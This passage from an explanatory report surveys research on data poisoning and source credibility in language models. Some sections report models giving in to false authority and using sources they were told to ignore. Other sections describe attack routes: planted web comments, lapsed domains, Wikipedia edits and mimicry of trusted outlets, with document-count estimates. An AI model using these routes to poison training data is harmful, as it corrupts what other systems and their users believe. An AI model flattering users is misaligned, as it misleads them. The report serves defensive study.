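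The models' answers tended to change abruptly after long periods of stability. When every passage was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. At four passages per step, that is fewer than 80 passages per fact on average, far fewer than Slocum and colleagues needed. But the training data consisted entirely of passages about these 52 facts. The training also severely impaired the models' commonsense reasoning, and when asked to justify a false answer, models trained for more than 1,000 steps often produced repetitive fragments.

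Some of the passages meant to be false may have been true. In one example, the wrong answer to what hockey players hit is "ball" instead of "puck", but the news-style passage describes a street hockey tournament, where players normally use a ball. A model trained on that passage may have learned something true about street hockey.

### Why define tags mattered but names did not

The credibility experiment seems to conflict with the evidence that models learn more from some sources than others. The names probably meant something to the model, since Schuster and colleagues found that models favour institutional sources when they read conflicting documents. Llama could also identify the warnings on its own training documents when asked. A model can evidently recognize a sign of reliability without learning more from text that carries it.

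One possible explanation is the lack of competing text. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the false version, although the model already knew the true one for most claims. Li and colleagues presented both versions equally often, so a slight advantage could determine which one the model favored. When nothing distinguished the sources, Pham and colleagues' Qwen3 model, trained on two conflicting answers, gave each an average probability of about 0.37, compared with 0.60 for an answer that had no rival.

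But competition can't be the whole explanation, because the define tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments and the newspaper style in Li and colleagues' experiments both affected learning even without a rival claim.

The large number of documents may also have hidden an effect of credibility. If the credibility experiment used the full set of 40,000, the model trained on at least four times as many documents as it usually needs to acquire a belief. Scores on open questions were already close to their maximum, so the names of famous institutions could barely raise them. A famous name might speed up learning at 2,000 documents but have no visible effect by 40,000.

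Results on the Context Comparison test are some evidence against this explanation. Scores kept rising as the researchers added documents and fell when the documents used everyday language, so the test could detect at least one kind of change to the text. The names made no noticeable difference to these scores either. They might still have had an effect too small to notice, and Slocum and colleagues' data can't rule this out because they varied credibility and quantity in separate experiments.

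An experiment with far fewer documents shows that text without institutional authority can influence a model. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which made up less than 2% of the training text. The posts claimed there had been more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. In three training runs, the models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The experiment varied whether the posts were true, not how credible they looked, so an official-looking report might have had a larger effect.

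The best-supported explanation is that a name inside a document is a weaker signal than a define tag. A tag was always the same string, and the model learned how reliable it was from thousands of examples in the experiment. The institutions varied between documents, and a document could state its claim before naming any of them. Define tags had a weaker effect when they came after the claim. Slocum and colleagues began each document with a fixed tag, but they used the same one for every version, so it did not distinguish the credible ones.

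Removing the names also left most other reliability signals in place, since an academic paper without affiliations still has the structure, vocabulary and spelling of an academic paper. Those features are closer to the ones Li and colleagues found to matter, and only the rewrite that changed the vocabulary weakened belief. Li and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Slocum and colleagues' if models respond more to a text's general style than to the institutions it mentions. This explanation fits the data but is unproven, because the simplified documents differed from the originals in more than style.

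Real names may also have a drawback. A model has learned a lot about a famous university, and some of it may conflict with the invented research that a document attributes to the university. This conflict could cancel out any benefit from the university's reputation. Comparing real institutions with invented ones can't separate the two effects, because the model has learned neither a reputation nor conflicting facts for the invented ones.

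## Do models weigh sources the same way when reading them to answer a question?

When models read sources to answer a question, they generally favour government bodies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. But repeating the less favoured source's claim can reverse this preference, and models often use information from sources they rate as unreliable.

As explained earlier, reading a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so this evidence bears only indirectly on data poisoning.

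The evidence still matters because, if nothing in the prompt explains why a model favours a civil registry over a social media account, the preference must come from training. The model also processes a training document in much the same way as a prompt, so whatever it has learned about civil registries can affect its predictions while it trains on a document from one. These experiments can't show whether it then learns more from the registry's claims.

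### When two sources disagree

Schuster and colleagues gave models two tables about the same invented person, building or organisation, identical except for one value. In one example, Sarah Kim's date of birth was 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers built 7,440 such pairs. They used tables so that writing style, which affects learning during training, could not influence the choice.

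Each model answered once without any sources and once with a source named above each table. The preference for a source is the change in the probability of its answer, which here is answer A:

$$\text{preference} = p(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - p(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

For example, if naming the sources raises the probability of A from 50% to 70%, the model prefers A's source by 20 points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because many models favour either the first table or the second.

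The tests covered 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, in the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All 13 preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Across all the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second.

The researchers invented all the sources, so none had a track record. Going only by the names, models favoured a newspaper called something like the "Herald" over a username. They also favoured newspapers with a high stated circulation and social media accounts with many stated followers. The preference for high circulation disappeared when the researchers presented the same figures as article numbers, so large numbers alone did not produce it. A newspaper's name and circulation figure are both signals that anyone writing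 a web page can type in.

### Repetition against authority

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users who outnumbered it or repeated themselves. The table shows how far, on average, each arrangement moved the models' preference compared with when each side supplied one table.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift | Which side the models favoured |
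|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.17 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 points | Social media |

A second user's agreement had little effect unless the text appeared twice. Repeating the text had nearly the full effect even when both copies came from the same user and the second therefore added no evidence. The models responded mainly to the amount of text rather than the number of people who supported the claim.

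Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually didn't restore the original ranking, except in the largest Llama model.

Further training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers with repeated text as the original model gave without it. The training penalty had two parts:

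$$\text{penalty} = 0.2\,D(\text{original, no repeat} \,\|\, \text{new, no repeat}) + 0.8\,D(\text{original, no repeat} \,\|\, \text{new, repeat})$$

Here $D$ measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ, and is zero when they match. The first part keeps the new model's ordinary preferences close to the original's. The second penalizes any change that repetition causes.

The researchers trained the model with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users. They also added an instruction to consider credibility. When the original model chose between a table without a source and one from a government agency, repetition shifted its preference by 45.9 points. After training, the shift fell by 79.2%, to 9.55 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. This shows that training can make a model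 less sensitive to repeated text in a prompt, at least for simple tables and one small model. It doesn't show how repeated documents in the training data affect a model.

### Rating sources and acting on the ratings

A model's stated preference between sources does not reliably predict how it uses them. Schuster and colleagues also prompted their models to say which of two sources was more credible, without any tables, and compared the answers with the models' earlier choices. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as before and significantly stronger. In 38, it was the opposite of the preference shown in the earlier choices.

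The gap can be much larger when a model has to ignore a source altogether. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. Each document carried a web address or other source label. The models then did three tasks, always with instructions to disregard untrustworthy sources:

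- Answer a question when the only relevant document was an anonymous forum post from 4chan, a piece of fan fiction or an unattributed conspiratorial text. The right response was to decline.
- Answer a question when a good source and a poor one gave different figures.
- Write a factual summary from a good source and a poor one without using the poor one.

The table gives the range of error rates across the sources. The poor sources in the last two columns also include Reddit, a moderated discussion forum.

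| Model | Only a poor source | Two conflicting sources | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–34% | 20–79% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–79% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–29% | 5–67% |

All the models could identify the better sources when asked separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was "not a factual source" and needed caution, but then included in its summary a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

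In the first two tasks, models used a source's quality fairly well to choose between competing answers, but most repeated a poor source almost every time when it had no competitor. A claim planted on an unreliable page about a subject that no one else covers may therefore influence an answer nearly as much as one on a reliable page would. Obscure subjects also suit someone poisoning training data, as noted earlier.

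Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting conflicting details into them. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8% on these articles, compared with an average of 20.3% on the generated documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 24.0%, compared with 9.3%. The researchers suggest that the real articles were harder to tell apart because both were written as news. If so, imitating a trusted source's style could help an attacker, but the two sets of documents also differed in other ways.

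Of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, the three that reason step by step before answering (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did much better than GPT-4o at resolving most contradictions. More recent evidence is less encouraging about whether the problem will shrink as models improve. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* tested 13 models, including GPT-5, on questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. After a model answered, the researchers told it that a named news site gave a different figure, ranging from one-third to three times the true value, and asked again.

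A site's reliability hardly affected how far the models changed their answers. Its popularity had about twice the effect, which was still small. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true figures, but no better at favouring reliable sites. Instructions such as to rate the source before answering improved some aspects of the models' performance.

Schuster and colleagues found a clear ranking, but their experiment compared government agencies with social media users, while this one compared news sites with one another. Models may be able to distinguish a newspaper from a social media user but make little use of the difference between careful and careless newspapers. If so, a mimic gains most of the advantage just by looking like a news site.

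### Claiming a good record

Some of the newest models also respond to statements in a prompt about a source's accuracy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied who endorsed it.

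The models followed a false claim more often when it came from an expert, a textbook or several agreeing sources than when the user stated it as a belief. In another version, the prompt described an independent source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The higher the stated accuracy, the more often the models adopted the source's wrong answer. When the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source.

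Following a source that really is right 90% of the time can be sensible, even if it is wrong this time. But the models were vulnerable because they could not check the figure, which was just another sentence in the prompt. The result resembles the define-tag experiments, except that there the models learned how reliable the tag was from training examples, so a mimic could not have gained the same trust just by claiming to be reliable.

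Making models less credulous can also make them less likely to accept correct information. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed sources described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of these cases, the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong.

Shapira and colleagues found that giving in to users and accepting correct answers from reliable sources depend partly on the same weights in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, they set to zero 1,000 weights that supported giving in to the user. On held-out questions, Llama then gave in 37.5% of the time instead of 57.4%. Its shift towards correct answers from reliable sources also fell by about half, although the researchers had not used such cases to select the weights. When they selected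 weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same. Making a model resist false authority might therefore also make it resist genuine corrections.

A source's authority also depends on whether the claim sounds like something the source would say. Guan asked models to rate obscure New Age statements attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had found the physicist more credible. Six models, each tested in two formats, favoured the spiritual leader in 10 of 12 cases and showed almost no difference in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, still meaningless, the models favoured the physicist in 10 of 12 cases. Guan used only two statements of each kind, but the reversal suggests that a prestigious name may do little to make a planted claim more credible if the claim doesn't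 sound like that source.

### An outlet's name above the article

The most detailed evidence of how an outlet's identity affects a model comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed such models screenshots of news articles on neutral subjects, such as a reservoir or a telescope, under the names of eight real outlets. They asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

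$$\text{credibility} = \log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}$$

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely. In the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the New York Times averaged 6.32, which makes "Yes" more than 500 times as likely as "No". The National Enquirer averaged −4.59, which makes "No" about 100 times as likely as "Yes". The ranking largely matched ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, with a correlation of 0.88. That figure is very uncertain because it is based on only eight outlets.

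The four highly rated outlets had a broadsheet layout and the other four a tabloid one, so the cleanest comparisons are between outlets with the same layout. The Daily Mail scored 1.48, about six points above the National Enquirer, for the same articles. Only the name at the top differed, so it must have caused the gap. An outlet's logo also had an effect when its name didn't appear in plain text.

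To find where this happens, the researchers ran the model on two screenshots that differed only in the outlet's name. They copied the model's internal state at one layer from the first run into the second and checked whether the credibility score shifted toward that of the first run. Copying had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the 28 layers, then began to have a sharp effect at layer 19. The researchers conclude that the judgement forms in layers 19 to 21. They found the same effect at about the same relative depth in InternVL3-8B, a model from another family.

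Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational wording. The outlet's name affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. On average, the model rated poorly sourced articles from respected outlets as credible and well-sourced articles from the other outlets as not credible. It could tell the two versions apart when asked whether they cited specific sources, so it had not simply failed to read them.

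However, the main question was about the source rather than the article, so it is unsurprising that the outlet's name counted for more. The experiment is another measurement of how models rate sources, not of whether they would accept a particular claim, and models don't always act on their ratings.

A name's effect depended heavily on where it appeared. The outlet's name outweighed the sourcing in five of the seven models, and its web address did in four. Authorities mentioned within the article had very little effect in any model, and bylines never outweighed the sourcing. Similarly, in the training experiment by Slocum and colleagues, adding the names of famous institutions to documents didn't help a false claim take hold. Both results suggest that being the apparent publisher of a text matters more than being mentioned in it, although no one has tested this directly in training.

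Liao and Cao warn that someone could exploit the effect by giving weak material the name of a trusted outlet or by making sound material look as if it came from a distrusted one, since a name in an image doesn't prove where the article came from. They argue that publishing the finding is justified because models in use already behave this way and knowing the mechanism helps people detect and reduce the effect. Adjusting the model's internal state reduced the credibility gap between respected and less respected outlets by 41%, and telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the gap by 89%.

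### What might carry over to training

In one experiment that measured both, repetition had a stronger effect than source identity. Before its extra training, Gemma 3 4B preferred a government agency over a social media user by only 3.4 points, while repeating the user's claim once moved the model by 33.2 points. Source identity still had some influence, since repetition had an even larger effect when neither table named a source.

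Repetition probably matters in training too, but for a different reason. Each copy of a claim produces another update to the weights, whereas a repeated passage in a prompt only gives the model more text to draw on. Training experiments, such as Krestnikov's with unequal mixtures of correct and false solutions, are therefore better evidence. Agreement and repetition are also largely the same in training, because a second source that supports a claim usually does so in another document, which adds both an endorsement and an extra copy.

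The preference for institutions is less certain to carry over to learning. Define tags and newspaper style affected learning, but the institutional names in Slocum and colleagues' documents had no noticeable effect. If outlet identity affects learning, the effect is most likely to appear when a name or web address comes at the start of a document, since define tags worked better before a claim than after it.

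The best-supported finding in both settings is that models can rate a source's reliability without acting on the rating. The warnings on Slocum and colleagues' documents did little to stop models from learning plausible claims. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will learn little from a document that imitates a trusted source just because it can recognize the imitation.

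## Can source labels added by the trainer stop imitation?

A writer can copy a newspaper's tone but can't choose the address that a developer's crawler records when it fetches the page. In several experiments, labels based on such records helped models learn more from the same amount of text. It is unknown whether the labels also stop a model from learning planted claims, because the studies didn't plant any. Even accurate labels wouldn't expose every planted claim, since outsiders can often place text on trusted sites.

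A label could protect a model in two ways. The model could learn how reliable a site has been, as it did with the define tags, and learn less from sites that are often wrong. It could also tie a false claim to the address of the site that published it, so the claim hardly affects the model's ordinary answers.

A label probably needs a track record before it does either. The define tags had one, but the warnings on Slocum and colleagues' documents did not, and they did little to stop models from learning plausible claims.

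### Marking the useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a very simple label by training small models from scratch on invented biographies. They measured the models' knowledge in bits. For example, a birthplace picked at random from 200 cities carries about 7.6 bits. Their main measure was

$$\text{capacity ratio} = \frac{\text{bits of knowledge stored}}{\text{number of parameters}}$$

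The ratio was about 2 for models exposed to each fact 1,000 times and about 1 for models exposed to each fact 100 times.

The researchers then diluted these useful biographies with junk, which made up seven of every eight tokens. The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the same person seldom appeared twice. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put the same special token in front of every useful biography, capacity fell only by a factor of 2. A model with 100 million parameters might thus store 100 million bits of useful knowledge without the junk, 5 million with it, and 50 million with the junk and the label.

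More repetition also helped. With 300 exposures to each fact, models trained with source labels stored as much as models trained on each fact 100 times without any junk data. Models trained without labels still stored only a third as much.

Nobody told the models what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can learn on its own which sources are rich in knowledge. They suggest adding domain names such as wikipedia.org to the start of web pages.

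But the useful biographies were no truer than the junk. The same random generator produced both, and they differed only in how often their facts recurred. When the junk covered just 1,000 people and repeated their details many times, it didn't impair the models' learning of the useful facts. The models apparently learned to favour text whose facts would recur. A site that repeats one false story many times would meet that standard as well as an encyclopedia does.

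### Real addresses in pretraining

Gao and colleagues applied the idea to real web pages. Their method, described earlier, puts each page's domain name above it for the first 90% of pretraining and omits the names for the last 10%. They left the names out of the loss because training the model to predict them slightly worsened the results.

The final stage without labels matters a great deal. When given no labels, a model trained with them throughout averaged 50.3% on ten general tests, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. A model trained with both stages averaged 56.7%.

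These figures are for models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The researchers also found gains with models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with three collections of web text, though they had the resources for only one training run per condition.

Only one of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, measured resistance to common misconceptions. The labelled model scored 38.5% and the ordinary one 35.2%. But two models trained without labels, one on more data and the other on more carefully selected data, both scored 37.8%, so most of the improvement could come from generally better training.

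Random strings worked as well as real addresses, as long as each site kept the same string. Like a define tag, a label doesn't need to mean anything at the start, and it seems to help by showing which pages belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to favour useful sources, or that it may only organize what it learns better, without distinguishing good sources from bad ones. In the second case, the labels would not make the model rely less on a bad site.

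The final stage could also weaken any protection. A planted page that appears in the last 10% of training has no label, so the model can assess it only by its text.

### Choosing an address in the prompt

After training, anyone using such a model can put a web address before a question, and the model then tends to continue as a page from that site might. Gao and colleagues tried this with a real trivia site and a notoriously offensive forum, without giving the model any worked examples.

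| Address in front of the question | Score on commonsense questions |
|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| boards.4chan.org | 53.6% |
| www.factmonster.com | 60.9% |

The researchers also had the models write 4,096 short texts and scored them with a program that detects abusive language. Starting a text with Wikipedia's address lowered the scores of both the ordinary and the labelled model, but the labelled model's fell more.

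An operator could use this by silently putting a trusted site's address before every question to a chatbot. If the model had associated a false claim with a hoax site during training, the trusted address might keep the claim out of its answers. This wouldn't help if the false claim had appeared on the trusted site.

The address can be invented. Gao and colleagues made up names such as factquizmaster.com to suit particular tests, and these raised the labelled model's average from 56.7% to 57.2%, presumably because the model had learned what the words in an address tend to indicate. A mimic might exploit this by registering a site with a factual-sounding name, which the crawler would then record accurately. Using random strings as labels would prevent this, apparently without impairing learning.

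### Which labels help

Two follow-ups from 2025 compared kinds of label by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The first, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), tested full web addresses, quality scores and topics. Only the addresses sped up learning. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

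This advantage appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the model with addresses averaged 46.9% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary model. The researchers also tried Gao and colleagues' two-stage method and found no gain, possibly because they used different data and tests. The 33% saving is therefore less certain than the original results suggest.

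The second follow-up, *Beyond URLs* by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), found that quality scores and topics do help if they are detailed enough. A score from 3 to 5 made no difference, but with a two-digit version of the same score, training on 60 billion tokens again worked as well as training on 100 billion without it. The table shows the average on nine tests after 100 billion tokens.

| Label in front of each page | Average score |
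|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full address | 47.7% |
| Domain name only | 47.2% |
| Rest of the address only, after the domain name | 46.9% |
| Detailed quality score | 47.3% |
| Rough quality score | 46.6% |
| Detailed topic | 47.3% |
| Rough topic | 46.7% |

The differences are small, but they matter for security because a mimic can influence some of these labels. The last part of a web address often summarizes the page, and whoever publishes the page usually chooses it. Using the domain name alone loses about half of the gain. The developer attaches the quality score, but it comes from a program that rates how educational the author's text looks, so a falsehood written like a textbook could earn a high score.

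At least one developer uses such labels at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 196 billion parameters whose pretraining text carried labels for type of content, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was also trained to predict the labels. After that, it only received them as input. The developers say they used the labels to make learning faster and more efficient, and don't present them as a defence.

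None of these studies trained a model on planted claims to see whether labels reduced the claims' effect. The comparisons of labels measured general knowledge, reasoning and language skills, not resistance to falsehoods, except for Gao and colleagues' use of TruthfulQA. Ahdritz and Kleiman think more capable models trained with source labels could learn to judge sources better, but they describe the existing ones as small proofs of concept.

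The closest evidence on competing claims concerns facts that differ between countries. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on news articles, with or without labels for each article's address, country and continent. They asked questions such as which agency publishes the census, once with each of two country labels, and counted how often the model's preference moved to the right answer for each label.

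Training with labels raised this rate from 6.0% to 7.8% in models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% in models with 3 billion. A model can evidently store two competing answers and use a label to choose between them, but training with labels added little to the effect of a label in the prompt. Each answer was true in its own country, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would use labels to tell true answers from false ones.

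### Borrowing a trusted site's address

An accurate label identifies the site a text came from, but not who wrote it. An attacker can post a comment under a news article, and the comment will normally carry the same address as the article. An attacker can also edit an open encyclopedia, or take over a domain name after its owner lets it lapse. In each case the crawler records the address correctly, and the planted text gets the label of a site whose reputation other people built.

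*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) credits Carlini and colleagues with demonstrating two of these routes in 2024. One was to edit Wikipedia. The other was to take over lapsed web addresses in datasets that list addresses without supplying the files, which gives the new owner control over what later users download.

Graf and colleagues studied public comments, which appear on a far wider range of sites. They estimate that about 0.13% of crawled documents could carry planted comments into training, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of documents in one large open dataset. They simulated the comments on saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites.

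To see what such text does to a model, they pretrained models of five sizes on web text that included a small proportion of comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 short questions with answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. They measured how often the model rated the answer naming the favoured company as more probable than the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted comments did so between 51% and 57% of the time.

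The next table shows how many percentage points the comments added, first after pretraining and then after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond as an assistant. The share of the effect that remained after tuning is in brackets. The columns show how much of the pretraining text was planted comments.

| Parameters | 0.001% of text | 0.01% of text | 0.1% of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0, then 1.8 (60%) | 9.5, then 5.5 (58%) | 18.6, then 7.4 (40%) |
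| 150 million | 4.7, then 3.1 (66%) | 16.0, then 5.3 (33%) | 20.1, then 5.6 (28%) |
| 260 million | 6.5, then 4.2 (65%) | 15.1, then 2.9 (19%) | 19.6, then 4.9 (25%) |
| 709 million | 11.1, then 1.5 (14%) | 17.6, then 2.7 (15%) | 20.7, then 0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2, then 2.3 (21%) | 18.7, then 3.3 (18%) | 19.0, then 2.6 (14%) |

Before tuning, the comments clearly affected models of every size, and the smallest amount of them affected larger models more than smaller ones. After tuning, the two largest models kept between 4% and 21% of the effect. This remaining effect was at most 3.3 points, which is hard to tell from chance with so few test questions.

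These figures come from comments formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily catch. Comments without that format had almost the same effect before tuning, adding 17 to 20 points at the highest dose. After tuning, they had almost no effect on the two largest models. This is reassuring about chatbots, but commercial models are far larger and are tuned differently.

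Graf and colleagues did not measure whether a claim influences a model more when it appears on a respected site. Testing this would require training on identical comments from respected and obscure sites and comparing the results. The define tags worked best when they came first, so a label at the top of a page might affect how much the model learns from everything below it, including the comments. The model might also distinguish comments from articles by their style and learn from them differently despite the shared label.

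### Labels for parts of a page

A developer could remove comments before training or give them their own label. This would stop comments from being trusted as if they were the site's own articles. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately but haven't tested how well it works.

Finding the comments automatically looks feasible. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to locate the parts of a page that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and posts. They first removed all the text, leaving only the code that arranges the page, so nothing an outsider had written could mislead the model.

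They compared the results with labels made by hand, using a score called F1 that is 1 when there are no misses or false alarms. The model scored 0.997 on Reddit, 0.879 on the travel site Booking and 0.840 on GitLab, a site for software projects. On all three sites, false alarms were more common than misses. A developer using these labels in training would therefore lose some good text but let through relatively little text from outsiders.

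Nikolić and colleagues designed the method to protect AI agents while they browse, so their results don't show whether a model would learn less from a comment with its own label. The method also assumes that the site owner is honest, so it doesn't protect against someone who takes over a lapsed domain. Separating outsiders' text is little help on Wikipedia, where outsiders write the articles.

Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and flagging new comments. A similar comparison might expose a lapsed domain if the site's content changed abruptly. But updating a news story also changes a page abruptly, and the researchers didn't measure how many honest pages such a check would flag.

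### Signed provenance

A publisher could digitally sign each article with a key that only the publisher holds. Anyone could use the matching public key to check who signed the article and whether someone had altered it since. The developer would base its label on the signature instead of the address.

Signatures would block several ways of exploiting trust in a source. The new owner of a lapsed domain wouldn't have the old owner's key, and a commenter's text would fall outside the signature if the publisher signed only its own articles. A copied article with one altered sentence would fail the check. A developer would have to check the signature against the original file before cleaning it for training, because cleaning also changes the text.

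However, a signature proves only where a text came from. A publisher's honest mistake would carry a valid signature, and so would a lie from a source that had patiently built up a good record. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of false entries in the stored memories of AI agents, also distinguishes an accurate record of origin from the truth of the content. It discusses how text can lose its record of origin when an agent summarizes it or a trusted tool repeats it, and proposes making that record permanent when the text is first stored.

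Pretraining has a similar weak point, because some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, about two thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived in substance. If the developer labelled the new text as its own, those claims would get a better label than they had before, so each rewritten page would need to keep the label of its original.

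None of the pretraining experiments described here used signed text, so we can't estimate from them how much signatures would reduce a model's tendency to learn planted claims. Signatures would also help little until many publishers adopted them. Until then, a developer that trusted only signed pages would discard most of the web, including many accurate pages from small publishers.

### Counting copies as one source

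Source labels alone don't stop someone from repeating a claim across many sites, each with its own address. A developer could count all the copies as one source and train on the claim only as often as if it appeared on one page. This would block the crudest form of flooding and stop a group from using identical pages to make its source look well supported.

Developers already remove duplicate documents, but ordinary methods miss many copies of a planted comment. When Graf and colleagues added a filter that removes duplicates of whole documents, just as many planted comments survived. This is expected, since the same comment under two different articles leaves two different documents. Comparing passages instead of whole pages would catch such copies, but an attacker could get around that by rewording each one, which a language model can do easily.

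A stricter version would count all sites under the same control as one source, even if they word the claim differently. But the developer would have to know who controls each site, which neither an address nor a signature reveals if the owner uses several names. Graf and colleagues' filter does not test this approach, because it compared only documents.

If a developer counted every repeated statement only once, planted claims would be harder to learn, but so would the accurate facts that encyclopedias, textbooks and newspapers repeat. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored about half as much knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. The method therefore has to separate copies from independent reports that agree, but two newspapers printing the same news agency's story may look just like two sites under one owner.

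## When does weighting by reliability resist poisoning, and when does it help the mimic?

Weighting sources by reliability protects a model when trusted sources are accurate about a subject and an attacker can't easily imitate them. It helps a mimic when the truth comes mainly from sources the model trusts little, because a few credible-looking documents can then outweigh many accurate ones. A short calculation shows where weighting stops protecting the model and starts helping the mimic.

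### Adding up weighted documents

The calculation is an illustration, not a description of what a neural network computes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one true and one planted, and a reader initially considers them equally likely. Each document supports one answer, and the documents are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely.

A source with accuracy $a$ supports the right answer with probability $a$. One document from it therefore multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by $a/(1-a)$. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each document adds a fixed weight:

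$$w = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A source's weight is 2.94 at 95% accuracy, 0.41 at 60% and zero at 50%, where it is no better than a coin toss. The reader favours the answer whose sources have the larger total weight.

If $T$ truthful documents have an average weight of $w_T$, and each of the attacker's documents has a weight of $w_A$, the attacker wins with $n$ documents when

$$n > T\,\frac{w_T}{w_A}$$

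A reader who counted every document equally would accept the planted answer once $n$ exceeded $T$. Weighting therefore makes the attack harder exactly when the truthful documents weigh more, on average, than the attacker's.

If 20 documents from 95%-accurate sources are correct about a subject, their total weight is 58.9. An attacker whose documents look like the work of 60%-accurate sources needs 146 to outweigh them, compared with 21 if every document counted equally. A perfect mimic, whose documents the reader can't tell from trusted ones, also needs 21, so weighting helps the defender only by making the attacker do the work of imitation.

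Now suppose the only truthful documents are 20 low-trust ones, such as forum posts by residents about a local dispute. At 60% accuracy, their total weight is 8.11. Three perfect mimics outweigh them, with a total of 8.83. Weighting helps the mimics here, because they would have needed 21 documents against a reader who ignored reliability.

Most subjects have both trusted and less trusted sources. With weighting, a perfect mimic has to match the trusted documents one for one, but each mimic document cancels about seven low-trust ones. If 5 trusted documents and 100 low-trust ones contain the true claim, the mimic needs 19 documents, compared with 106 without weighting. Weighting never raises the number of documents a perfect mimic needs, and usually lowers it when some of the truth comes from less trusted sources.

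These figures aren't estimates of how many documents a real attack would take, because real models depart from the formula in at least two ways. The formula gives a negative weight to a source that is usually wrong, so the reader would favour the opposite answer, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model still learned a little from a tag that was always wrong. The formula also assumes that documents are independent, but the models that Schuster and colleagues tested responded strongly to mere repetition.

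### Discounts without a bonus

The define-tag experiments gave stronger evidence that models discount bad sources than that they give good ones extra weight. If a source with no record is right 75% of the time, its weight is 1.10. A reader who only discounts bad sources also gives trusted sources 1.10, and still gives low-trust sources 0.41.

The table shows how many documents an attacker needs when 20 documents tell the truth.

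| Truthful documents | Attacker's documents | Equal counting | Bonus and discount | Discount only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Low-trust | 21 | 146 | 55 |
| Trusted | No record | 21 | 54 | 21 |
| Trusted | Perfect mimic | 21 | 21 | 21 |
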